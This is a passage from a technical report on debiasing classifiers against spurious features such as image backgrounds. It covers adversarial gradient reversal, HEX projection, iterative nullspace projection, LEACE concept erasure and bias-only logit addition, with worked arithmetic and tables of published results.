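| Training method | Ordinary test photographs | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
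| No bias head | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| Gradient reversal | 94.6% | 83.6% |
| Uniform-output loss | 95.2% | 85.3% |
| Uniform-output loss and reversal | 95.8% | 89.4% |
| Entropy term | 95.9% | 88.5% |
| Entropy term and reversal | 96.4% | 90.3% |

Plain gradient reversal closes much of the gap, and adding it to either of the other losses helps further. The ordinary test photographs had no public labels, so Kim and colleagues used the predictions of another network, trained on all 25,000 labelled pictures, as labels. Small differences in the column for ordinary photographs therefore deserve less weight than those in the last column.

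### Projecting the gradient

In the worked example, a reversal weight of 0.5 was too small to stop the encoder from strengthening the background. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, prevent this by removing the part of the task gradient that would help the adversary. Write $g$ for the encoder's task gradient and $v$ for its bias gradient. They replace the usual total with

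$$g \;-\; \frac{g\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v \;-\; \alpha\,v ,$$

where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$. The middle term removes the component of $g$ that lies along $v$, and the last term increases the bias loss as before.

In the example, $g = (-0.2,\,-0.2)$ and $v = (0,\,-0.2)$. The projection leaves $(-0.2,\,0)$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the total becomes $(-0.2,\,+0.1)$. The bird signal now grows while the background signal shrinks, which did not happen with plain reversal at the same weight. This method is less convenient than plain reversal because the program needs the two gradients separately and cannot just add the losses behind a reversal layer.

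Zhang and colleagues also have the adversary read the main classifier's output instead of an intermediate representation. If the adversary receives only that output, it enforces marginal invariance of the prediction to $b$. If it also receives the true label, it can improve only by finding information about $b$ beyond what the label gives, so it enforces invariance conditional on the label. They prove that the prediction meets the chosen requirement if training converges and the adversary is strong enough. However, their convergence result relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss that they acknowledge most neural networks do not meet.

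On census records, again with income as the label and sex as the feature, they trained a logistic regression with the conditional adversary. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates of the two groups nearly matched:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

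The error rates for men and women moved closer together mostly because the lower rates rose. False positives among women more than doubled, and the classifier missed more high-earning men, while its false negative rate for women hardly changed. Anyone using the method for robustness rather than fairness should check each group's error rates before accepting such a result.

At first the models often ended up closer to marginal than to conditional invariance, so Zhang and colleagues had to tune the training. They increased $\alpha$ with the square root of the number of steps $t$ and reduced the learning rate in proportion to $1/t$, so that the product of the two still went to zero. They report that the training is sensitive to its settings and quickly diverges when these are wrong.

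### Conditional adversaries

Reimers and colleagues built three versions of a penalty that pushes the network towards conditional invariance. Two estimate conditional dependence directly from each batch without an auxiliary network, one using mutual information and the other a kernel measure called HSIC. The third is adversarial and trains two auxiliary networks, one on the representation and one on the feature, to maximize the correlation between their outputs after subtracting from each output the part that the label predicts linearly. The main network then learns to reduce this partial correlation.

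The synthetic experiment used 600 tiny training images in which every cross was green and every square violet, with small random variations in colour. In the test images, colour and shape were unrelated. Ordinary training reached 81.9% accuracy when shape was the label and 79.1% when colour was.

| Penalty | Shape as label, unconditional | Shape as label, conditional | Colour as label, unconditional | Colour as label, conditional |
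|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| HSIC | 74.4% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 86.8% |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 86.7% |

The table's rows differ only in the conditioning, so they are good evidence that conditioning matters in data of this kind. With shape as the label, four earlier adversarial methods, including Kim and colleagues', scored between 73.6% and 77.1%, below ordinary training. They might have matched ordinary training with the adversary's weight near zero, but Reimers and colleagues kept the settings within the published ranges so that tuning could not disable the method.

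One of those four was the census adversary that receives the true label, which is also meant to produce conditional invariance. It scored 74.7% and 75.0%, so conditioning alone doesn't guarantee the gain. This may be because label and colour are perfectly correlated. The label "cross" implies a green image, so an adversary that receives the label has only the small colour variations left to predict.

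On real photographs of cats and dogs, the conditional HSIC penalty was up to 4.2 points better than the unconditional one, but only slightly better than ordinary training. It beat ordinary training by 0.1 to 1.8 points at seven of the eight intermediate levels of bias and was 1.0 point worse at the other. When fur colour matched the species in every training example, accuracy stayed near 62% with or without the penalty. Each species then had only one colour, so any representation met the conditional requirement on the training labels. A conditional adversary also needs training examples that conflict with the bias, and it can learn little when there are very few.

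### Attaching and tuning the head

The adversarial head can remove the spurious feature only from the layers below it. It should receive everything that the main head receives, because any path that bypasses it can carry the spurious feature to the prediction. Ganin and colleagues attached it to the last shared layer. Kim and colleagues attached it lower in a ResNet-18, with two residual blocks of the main classifier after that point. A head attached to the output, as in the census experiment, restricts only the prediction.

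A small bias head may miss information that a larger main head can use. The theory behind Ganin and colleagues' method therefore requires the bias head to be able to represent every function that the main head can. In their larger experiments, they gave the bias head two hidden layers of 1,024 units, but they call this choice arbitrary and think tuning it might help. Zhang and colleagues used a very simple adversary, which was enough because its only inputs were a single probability and a label.

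For the weight, Ganin and colleagues used a schedule that starts at zero and approaches 1:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1 ,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The weight reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. This gives the bias head time to learn something before the encoder starts to act on its gradient. If a few unusual examples produce very large gradients, clipping them is another remedy. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes earlier work that capped the gradient from the adversary for this reason.

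A reversal layer updates the whole network simultaneously, in one pass. Alvi and colleagues instead alternate, training the bias head until it stops improving and then updating the encoder against it. This keeps the head close to the best possible one, as the theory assumes, but takes more computation. The difference may not always matter. In a related method for adapting a classifier to new data, *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) replaced a three-step alternating procedure with a reversal layer and got about the same performance on image segmentation.

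Choosing the weight requires validation data in which the spurious correlation is absent or reversed. Reimers and colleagues tuned their methods on an unbiased validation set, which many projects won't have.

### Shortcuts in one part of the input

When the shortcut is hard to label but sits in a known part of the input, the adversary can predict the task label from that part alone. In natural language inference, for example, a model judges whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to tell. But on SNLI, a large dataset for the task, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets about 69% accuracy, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer.

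Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, used a network with separate encoders for the two sentences. They attached a reversal layer and a label classifier to the hypothesis encoder. The adversary performed as poorly as intended during training, and test accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%.

Belinkov and colleagues then froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier on its output. This classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model, so most of the shortcut was still in the representation. Elazar and Goldberg had found the same for demographic attributes in text. Belinkov and colleagues suspected that the shortcut survived in the word vectors, which training never updated. A new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy even when the encoder had random weights and used the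 same word vectors. The network's behaviour hardly improved either. Of ten words that signal "contradiction", such as "nobody" and "sleeping", four became less strongly linked to that prediction, three became more strongly linked and three stayed the same.

Belinkov and colleagues also tried a version without an extra head. They paired some hypotheses with a random premise, trained the network to predict the original label for those pairs, and reversed the gradient into the hypothesis encoder. At strong settings, this left less of the shortcut in the representation than the random encoder did. But test accuracy fell to 78.3%, and accuracy on a subset that other researchers had filtered to exclude the shortcut fell from 68.0% to 55.6%. If the method had removed only the shortcut, accuracy on that subset should not have dropped so far. The filtering may have been incomplete, but the encoder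 may also have lost information about what the hypothesis means.

Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, tested the same idea on questions about images. Their adversary predicted the answer from the question alone. They used VQA-CP, a benchmark in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so "tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport is…?" in training but rare in the test set. They also held out a tenth of the training data to measure accuracy when the answer frequencies stay the same.

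| Training method | Version 1, changed answers | Version 1, same answers | Version 2, changed answers | Version 2, same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 37.9% | 65.8% | 38.8% | 67.8% |
| Gradient reversal | 45.7% | 46.9% | 36.3% | 50.6% |
| Gradual reversal | 44.1% | 46.5% | 42.3% | 56.9% |

The best results on changed answers were records in 2019, but scores on familiar data fell by 19 points in version 1 and 11 in version 2. Grand and Belinkov could not fully explain why an earlier paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reported losses of only 1 to 4 points on ordinary data. They also chose their settings on the test set, as earlier work on this benchmark had done, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

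The gain in version 1 came entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.6% to 77.6%. Accuracy fell from 42.7% to 27.0% on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers. On familiar data, accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 87.0% to 65.3%. A network that had only stopped relying on the wording should do about equally well on both sets, unless one is much harder. This network did twelve points better on yes/no questions where the usual answers had changed, which suggests it had partly learned to answer against the training pattern. A reversed loss can reward this, and so does a benchmark that inverts the answer frequencies.

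Grand and Belinkov saw this instability in their gradients. They used separate weights for the adversary's loss and the reversal layer, and the best combinations paired a large value of one with a small value of the other. Many runs with a loss weight above 1 failed because the gradients exploded, while no run with a weight of 0.001 beat ordinary training. In version 2, the best schedule omitted the adversary's gradient for 2,000 steps and then raised its weight over the next 4,000, which turned a decline on changed answers into an improvement. Delaying the adversary did not help in version 1, where the shortcut was stronger and the network learned it about twice as fast.

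Their examples of individual errors suggest the same loss of useful information as the SNLI results. The adversarially trained networks often ignored important words in the question and answered according to whatever stood out in the picture.

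## Projecting the bias head's output out of the prediction

HEX, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses a calculation to subtract what a texture branch can predict, whereas an adversary has to keep learning as the encoder changes. They also tested ADV, a version with gradient reversal, and its average scores on two standard benchmarks were within a point of HEX's.

### A bias head that sees texture but not shape

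HEX doesn't need labels for $b$, because the texture branch serves as its bias head. Wang and colleagues started from the classic grey-level co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often a pixel of one grey level sits next to a pixel of another in a chosen direction. Ripples and leaves give different counts, but the matrix doesn't record where in the picture each pair was, so it contains little information about a bird's outline.

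They compared the matrix with other classic image descriptors on a mixture of four digit datasets. A classifier using the matrix identified the source dataset 95.2% of the time but the digit only 16.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing the digit at random. A classifier using SURF, another descriptor, identified the dataset 80.9% of the time and the digit 56.3% of the time.

Plain counting has no useful gradient, so they replaced the counts with trainable thresholds, reduced the 256 grey levels to 16, and fed the resulting 16 × 16 table to a small network. They trained this texture branch and an ordinary one-layer network to recognise digits, then tested what a simple classifier could predict from each. It predicted the digit with an accuracy of 0.161 from the texture branch and 0.447 from the ordinary network, but predicted the source dataset about equally well from both (0.738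 and 0.686). The texture branch had learned little about shape even though it was trained to recognise digits.

### A regression inside the minibatch

Let $h$ be the main encoder's representation and $g$ the texture branch's. A shared final layer $f$ reads both, and replacing either one with zeros gives three sets of logits:

$$F_A = f([h, g]), \qquad F_G = f([0, g]), \qquad F_P = f([h, 0]).$$

$F_A$ uses everything, $F_G$ only the texture and $F_P$ only the main encoder. Each is a matrix with one row per image in the minibatch and one column per class. HEX computes the training loss on

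$$F_L = \big(I - F_G(F_G^\top F_G)^{-1}F_G^\top\big)\,F_A .$$

This is the residual of an ordinary least-squares regression. For each class, the program predicts the corresponding column of $F_A$ from the columns of $F_G$ and subtracts the prediction from that column.

A batch of three images and a single column is enough to show the arithmetic. Let $F_A = (2, 1, 1)$ and $F_G = (1, 1, 0)$. The regression coefficient is

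$$\beta = \frac{F_G \cdot F_A}{F_G \cdot F_G} = \frac{2 + 1 + 0}{1 + 1 + 0} = 1.5,$$

so $F_L = (2,1,1) - 1.5\,(1,1,0) = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,1)$. The product of $F_L$ and $F_G$ is $0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0$, which means that no multiple of the texture logits can explain any more of the residual.

Plain subtraction fixes the coefficient at 1 regardless of the data, so it would give $(1, 0, 1)$, whose dot product with $F_G$ is 1. A more basic problem arises if the final layer is linear, because $F_A$ is then the sum of $F_P$ and $F_G$, apart from a constant. Subtracting $F_G$ just gives back $F_P$, including any texture that the main encoder has picked up on its own.

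The batch must contain more images than there are classes. With fewer images, $F_G^\top F_G$ has no inverse, and with an equal number, the regression can usually fit $F_A$ exactly, which leaves a residual of zero. A batch only slightly larger than the number of classes is also a poor choice, because projecting out the $K$ columns of $F_G$ would remove about $K/n$ of the variation in a batch of $n$ even if $F_G$ were pure noise. That is nearly all of the variation for 31 classes and 32 images, but about 5% for 7 classes and 128 images. Wang and colleagues also derived a version that adds a small number to the diagonal of $F_G^\top F_G$ and works for any batch size, but they found it slow and sensitive to noise, so they recommend larger batches.

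### Limits of the guarantee

Because the regression has no intercept, it makes the residual orthogonal to $F_G$ but not necessarily uncorrelated with it. In the example, the correlation with $F_G$ is 0.50 for $F_A$ and −0.76 for the residual, so the projection strengthens the correlation with the texture and reverses its sign. Adding a column of ones to the regression changes the residual to $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$, which is uncorrelated with $F_G$. One can add the average logit back afterwards.

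Even then, the result holds only for linear relations within one batch. The square of a texture logit may still predict the residual, and an image's $F_L$ depends on which other images share its batch.

The projection also applies to $F_L$, while the deployed classifier uses $F_P$. With a linear final layer, $F_L$ is what remains of $F_P$ after the projection (again apart from a constant). Any part of $F_P$ that lies along the texture logits therefore does not affect the loss, so training neither encourages nor discourages it, and it is back in the prediction at test time. This matters most for a pretrained encoder, which may rely on texture before HEX is switched on.

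### Results with HEX

Wang and colleagues got mixed results on Office, a dataset of images of 31 kinds of object taken from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a DSLR camera. They trained on two of these sources and tested on the third. The accuracies are low partly because they used older, hand-designed image features.

| Test source | No bias head | HEX, predicting with $F_P$ | HEX, predicting with $F_L$ |
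|---|---|---|---|
| DSLR | 0.405 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Webcam | 0.400 | 0.378 | 0.151 |
| Amazon | 0.112 | 0.147 | 0.055 |

HEX helped only on the Amazon images. Wang and colleagues point out that the webcam and DSLR pictures share backgrounds, so a classifier that ignores backgrounds should do worse on those two and better on Amazon. This fits the three results, but it is an after-the-fact explanation. The last column shows that $F_L$ did far worse than $F_P$ on Office, which is harder to reconcile with their report of no significant difference between the two on synthetic data. Good results with one are therefore weak evidence that the other will do well.

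For a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues placed animated faces showing seven expressions on seven backgrounds. Expression and background were correlated in the training and validation images but not in the test images. As the correlation grew, most methods lost accuracy, while HEX and ADV stayed fairly stable. When they replaced the texture branch with an ordinary network with access to the whole image, accuracy fell faster than with the other methods. They think the unrestricted branch learned the expression as well as the background, and the projection then removed both.

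The same replacement did not always hurt. Another experiment added surface patterns to handwritten digits and tested on a pattern absent from training. The unrestricted branch did best overall when the patterns were unrelated to the digits. When each pattern was associated with particular digits, the best results came from HEX and a variant that kept the texture branch but trained on $F_A$ without projection. So some of HEX's benefit may come from the second branch absorbing the texture, which is also how logit addition works. However, HEX had a clear lead in the hardest case.

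PACS contains seven kinds of object as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Networks train on three styles and are tested on the fourth:

| Test style | AlexNet, no bias head | HEX | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 63.3% | 66.8% | 64.1% |
| Cartoon | 63.1% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
| Photograph | 87.7% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Sketch | 54.0% | 56.3% | 60.1% |
| Average | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.3% |

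Fusion, the best competing method, combines three networks and needs a style label for each training image. HEX came within 0.1 points of it with one network and no style labels, a good result for 2019, though AlexNet was already an old architecture. Wang and colleagues had trouble training the whole network with HEX on this dataset, so they fine-tuned AlexNet normally, froze the lower layers, and used HEX only to train the top classifier. The PACS gains therefore come from using existing features differently, and the frozen layers may encode as much texture as before.

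They describe three further problems. The texture branch still picks up some shape, so HEX slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits, where there is no shortcut to remove. Accuracy can fluctuate dramatically during training, so the choice of checkpoint matters. They chose checkpoints by validation accuracy, but the validation faces had the same correlation as the training faces, so a checkpoint that used the background could have scored well.

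The remaining problem is that $F_G$ may learn nothing useful, which turns HEX into ordinary training. One reason is that, with a linear final layer, the projection removes the texture branch's own contribution to $F_A$, so the branch can't lower the loss by finding texture that predicts the label. The loss may even be lower if $F_G$ is noise, because the projection then leaves the shortcut in place. Adding a separate loss that trains $F_G$ to predict the label should counteract this, but Wang and colleagues saw no significant difference when they tried it on their synthetic data.

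### Projecting out a supplied variable

If $b$ is available for every training example, the texture branch is unnecessary. *Metadata Normalization* (2021) puts the same regression inside the network as a layer. This layer regresses each feature's values across the batch on the supplied variables and passes only the residual to the next layer. In the bird example, the variable would be a column that records water or land. A fixed column can't degenerate into noise, and one can place the layer early in the network or use several at different depths.

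The projection still depends on the batch. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) deals with this by making the regression coefficients trainable parameters of the network. They are learned from all the training examples instead of one batch, and a penalty on the regression error keeps them close to the least-squares solution.

### Iterative nullspace projection

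Other methods project the representation itself, usually after the encoder is trained. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict $b$ from $h$, then project $h$ onto the nullspace of the classifier's weights, the set of vectors for which its output is always zero. A new classifier can usually still predict $b$ from other directions in $h$, so they repeat both steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common value. For a deep network, they freeze the encoder, apply the combined projection and retrain only the last layer.

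A variant of this method comes closer to conditional invariance. In each round, the classifier for $b$ trains only on examples with one randomly chosen task label, so the projection removes differences within the classes.

In one test, the classifier had to recognise the sentiment of tweets, and the feature to remove was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. Ravfogel and colleagues varied how strongly sentiment was linked to dialect. The gap below is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates.

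| Share of positive tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The ordinary classifier gets more accurate as the link strengthens, presumably because the test tweets have the same skew and the shortcut works on them. Some loss of accuracy from the projection is therefore desirable. But a classifier that had lost only the shortcut should stay near the 0.75 of the balanced case. At 70%, accuracy with the projection fell to 0.66, so the projection apparently removed some of the sentiment information too.

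The method also removes many directions. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) used it to erase part-of-speech information from a language model's representation. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than guessing.

### LEACE and what "linearly unrecoverable" means

Much of that repetition is unnecessary. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear predictor of $b$ can beat a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of $b$, or equivalently, every component of $h$ has zero covariance with $b$. Equalising the averages is therefore enough, and it takes a single step.

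LEACE does this while changing $h$ as little as possible in mean squared distance. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average representations of water and land photographs, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of $h$. For a feature with two values, the formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

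The fraction is a linear estimate of how far $h$ lies towards the "water" end, and LEACE moves $h$ back along $\delta$ by that amount. The calculation needs only $h$, so it works on new photographs whose background nobody has recorded, unlike the regression on supplied variables. Leaving out $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a simpler method, mean projection, which also equalises the averages but usually changes $h$ more. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and disturbed the remaining word vectors less.

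"Linearly unrecoverable" is a narrow guarantee. Suppose one number in $h$ is −1 or +1, equally often, for land photographs and −3 or +3, equally often, for water photographs. Both averages are zero, so LEACE would leave this number unchanged, but its square identifies the background every time. With equal numbers of each background, even a linear rule can beat chance. Answering "water" whenever the number exceeds 2 is right for every land photograph and half of the water ones, an accuracy of 75%. The theorem concerns the average of a convex loss such as cross-entropy, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that linear scores can still be informative under AUC when the averages are equal.

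Real representations contain nonlinear traces like this. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of nullspace projection to word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying a word's gender association from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance. One classifier's failure to recover the feature therefore doesn't show that the feature is gone. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) adds a second, nonlinear stage after a LEACE projection. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging $h$, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

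*Erasing the Wrong Thing* stresses that the guarantee also covers the dataset as a whole, not each class within it. LEACE therefore imposes a linear form of marginal invariance, which has drawbacks when the feature and the label are correlated. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between $h$ and the task label while still equalising the averages.

Belrose and colleagues' fairness test shows why the difference between the whole dataset and a single class matters. They erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting restored most of the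 bias that erasure had removed, even though the linear guarantee still held.

### Projection during training

All of this assumes a fixed encoder. If the encoder trains with a projection in place, it receives no gradient along the erased directions, but it can still lower the loss by encoding the background in another direction. Belrose and colleagues raised a related concern in 2023, that gradient descent might get around such a constraint by encoding the feature nonlinearly.

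Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, refit LEACE every five epochs to deal with the problem of new directions. Their networks send compressed images or speech over a noisy channel, and they want to hide an attribute such as gender from whoever receives the representation. They fit a separate projection for each task label, which gives a linear form of conditional invariance on the data used for fitting. The true label is unknown in use, so the network chooses the projection based on a preliminary prediction.

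On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the attribute, task accuracy was 86.2%, and a neural network newly trained on the representation recovered gender only 54.8% of the time. This evidence for the projection is weaker than it seems. The same model leaked only about 2 points more with no privacy mechanism. The full system also included gradient reversal and several other penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate LEACE. An attacker who saw only the predicted labels got 57.4%. Those predictions are computed from the representation, so an attacker with the whole representation should be able to do at least as well, and the one that scored 54.8% evidently missed some of the gender information in it.

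Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, come closer to the setting of this report, with an actual bias head whose weights define the projection. A frozen vision model has two sets of trainable prompts, one for the task and one for the spurious feature, and each set has its own linear head. At every step, the program takes the bias head's current weights $W_b$, finds perpendicular unit vectors that span their rows, and collects them as the columns of a matrix $B$. The task features then become

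$$\tilde h = (I - BB^\top)\,h .$$

A matching projection removes the task head's directions from the bias branch, so that the bias head does not learn the label. This amounts to one round of nullspace projection per training step, which removes at most two directions.

Zhao and colleagues generated labels for the spurious feature automatically. They tested the two-branch design, with its projections, both on its own and with extra group labels from another method. The figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs:

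| Dataset | Generated labels only | With projection | Generated and extra labels | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.6% | 83.3% | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 84.4% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 91.8% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 71.8% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Coloured digits | 87.2% | 88.4% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

With only the generated labels, the projection helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two, though the losses are within the variation between runs. With the extra labels, it helped on all four datasets, by between 0.6 and 3.9 points. Label quality probably explains part of this. When Zhao and colleagues gave the two-branch network the true backgrounds for Waterbirds, it reached 90.4% without the extra labels. They did not test the true labels without the projection, so it's unclear how much the projection contributed to that result.

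Nonlinear encoding also occurs in practice. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training photograph. They found that projecting out the background's direction, or using LEACE, can leave the background in the covariance of the representation, where a quadratic classifier recovers it, much like the number that was ±1 on land and ±3 on water. They instead penalised how strongly the output responds to the background's direction, while letting $h$ still encode it. With penalties of this kind, they reached ceiling worst-group accuracy.

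Erasing quadratic information as well may not solve the problem. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) applied LEACE to the training data before training, and every network learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. A quadratic version had a larger effect on simple feedforward networks but backfired on two modern architectures. One of them, ConvNeXt, learned more easily than with any other kind of erasure.

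To keep a linear head from using the background, it is safest to put the projection directly before that head, because nonlinear layers in between can turn what LEACE leaves behind into a linear signal again. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's size after the first block of a trained network. The covariance with that measure fell to practically zero, but after one more attention sub-layer a linear predictor could predict the size almost as well as before. It is also safest to refit the projection whenever the encoder has changed.

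## Adding the logits of a bias-only model trained beforehand

Clark and colleagues carry out logit addition in two stages:

1. Train a bias-only model on the ordinary training set. Its input is the spurious feature or a restricted view of the example, and its target is the task label.
2. Freeze the bias-only model and train the main classifier. For each example, add the bias-only model's log-probabilities to the main classifier's logits, compute the cross-entropy loss on the sum, and update only the main classifier.

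After training, the main classifier predicts from its own logits, without the bias-only model. The bias-only model's input can be as small as a single number, such as the length of an answer, an example that comes up later with reward models.

Write $z_k$ for the main classifier's logit for class $k$, $p_k$ for its probability, and $r_k$ for the bias-only model's probability. During training, the combined prediction is

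$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \log r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat p_k \propto p_k\, r_k .$$

This method is the product of experts mentioned in the opening section. Adding the bias-only model's raw logits gives the same result as adding its log-probabilities, because the two differ by a constant that the softmax cancels.

### Why multiplying the probabilities works

Split the input into the spurious feature $b$ and everything else, $c$. Clark and colleagues assume that $b$ and $c$ are independent given the label. In the bird photographs this holds by construction, because the choice of background depended on the type of bird and not on the particular picture of it. Then

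$$P(y \mid b, c) \;\propto\; P(y \mid c)\,P(b \mid y, c) \;=\; P(y \mid c)\,P(b \mid y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid c)\,\frac{P(y \mid b)}{P(y)} .$$

The first step is Bayes' rule with $c$ held fixed, the second uses the independence assumption, and the third applies Bayes' rule again to $P(b \mid y)$. The left side is what a network learns from the training data. The bias-only model supplies $P(y \mid b)$, which leaves the main classifier to learn $P(y \mid c)$, the prediction from everything except the background, without needing a version of the photograph with the background removed.

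The formula also divides by the class prior $P(y)$, but Clark and colleagues leave this out. The classes are equally common in their sentence-pair data, their reading models can't easily represent a prior, and they wanted to remove the prior for the image questions anyway. The division matters for Waterbirds because only 23% of the training photographs show waterbirds, and the bias-only model's output already reflects that. Without the division, the main classifier learns $P(y \mid c)/P(y)$ and so treats the two classes as equally common. It would give a blurred bird that could be either kind a probability of 0.5 for "waterbird" instead of 0.23.

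An engineer may want this if worst-group accuracy is the main concern. If waterbirds will be as rare in deployment as in the training data, the engineer can subtract $\log P(y)$ from the bias-only model's logits during training, or add it to the main classifier's logits afterwards.

### The gradient on aligned and conflicting examples

The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is $\hat p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the true class. Take three classes, a main classifier whose logits are all zero, and a bias-only model that gives 0.8 to the class the shortcut points to and 0.1 to each of the others. If the shortcut is right 80% of the time, the pulls on the logits are as follows:

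| Training example | Pull towards true class, ordinary | Pull towards true class, logits added | Push on the shortcut's class, ordinary | Push on the shortcut's class, logits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned (80%) | 0.67 | 0.2 | +0.67 | +0.2 |
| Conflicting (20%) | 0.67 | 0.9 | −0.33 | −0.8 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.34 | +0.47 | 0 |

With the logits added, the gradient from a conflicting example is 4.5 times as large as that from an aligned one, and the average gradient towards the shortcut's class is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. Core features still receive a gradient because they point to the true class in both kinds of example, but the average gradient towards the true class is only about half as large as it is without the added logits.

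He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed the same loss independently and worked out its extremes. If the bias-only model is certain and right, the main classifier's gradient is zero and the example teaches it nothing. If the bias-only model gives every class the same probability, the gradient is the ordinary one. They also rewrite the loss as

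$$-\log \hat p_y \;=\; -\log p_y \;+\; \log \sum_k r_k\, p_k \;+\; \text{constant},$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty that grows as the two models' predictions overlap.

*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes the remaining extreme, in which the bias-only model is certain and wrong. Suppose there are two classes and the bias-only model's log-odds for the right one are −5. A main classifier with log-odds of +5 already gives the right class a probability of 0.993, so in ordinary training the loss gradient with respect to its log-odds would have a magnitude of only 0.007. Adding the two models' log-odds gives zero, which raises the magnitude to 0.5, so the main classifier keeps learning from the example.

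Clark and colleagues compared the product with a simpler baseline that multiplies each example's loss by $1 - r_y$, where $r_y$ is the bias-only model's probability for the true class. In the three-class example, this weights aligned examples by 0.2 and conflicting ones by 0.9. The class the shortcut indicates still has the largest total weight, $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ compared with $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ for each of the others, so a classifier that saw only the shortcut would learn to give that class a probability of 47%. Dividing each loss by $r_y$ instead would make the three total weights equal.

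### Accurate probabilities

The average push is zero only if the bias-only model is calibrated, meaning that it is right as often as its probabilities imply. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for any $r$, the main classifier that minimizes this loss has probabilities proportional to $P(y \mid x)/r$. An error in $r$ therefore causes the inverse error in the main classifier.

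Suppose again that the shortcut is right 80% of the time and that nothing else in the input helps. The ideal main classifier should then give each class one third:

| Probability the bias-only model gives the shortcut's class | Probability the main classifier learns for that class |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |

If the bias-only model is underconfident, the main classifier still learns part of the shortcut, and if it is overconfident, the main classifier learns to lower its score for the label the shortcut favors, so it still relies on the shortcut. Clark and colleagues warn that the bias-only model may overfit the training examples it shares with the main classifier, which is a likely cause of overconfidence. They expect this to be rare because bias-only models are usually very simple.

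### Learning how much bias to add

The independence assumption often fails in language. Something else in the input may reveal that the shortcut is unreliable for this example, and a bias-only model that can't see it will then be confidently wrong. Clark and colleagues let the main classifier scale the bias for each example:

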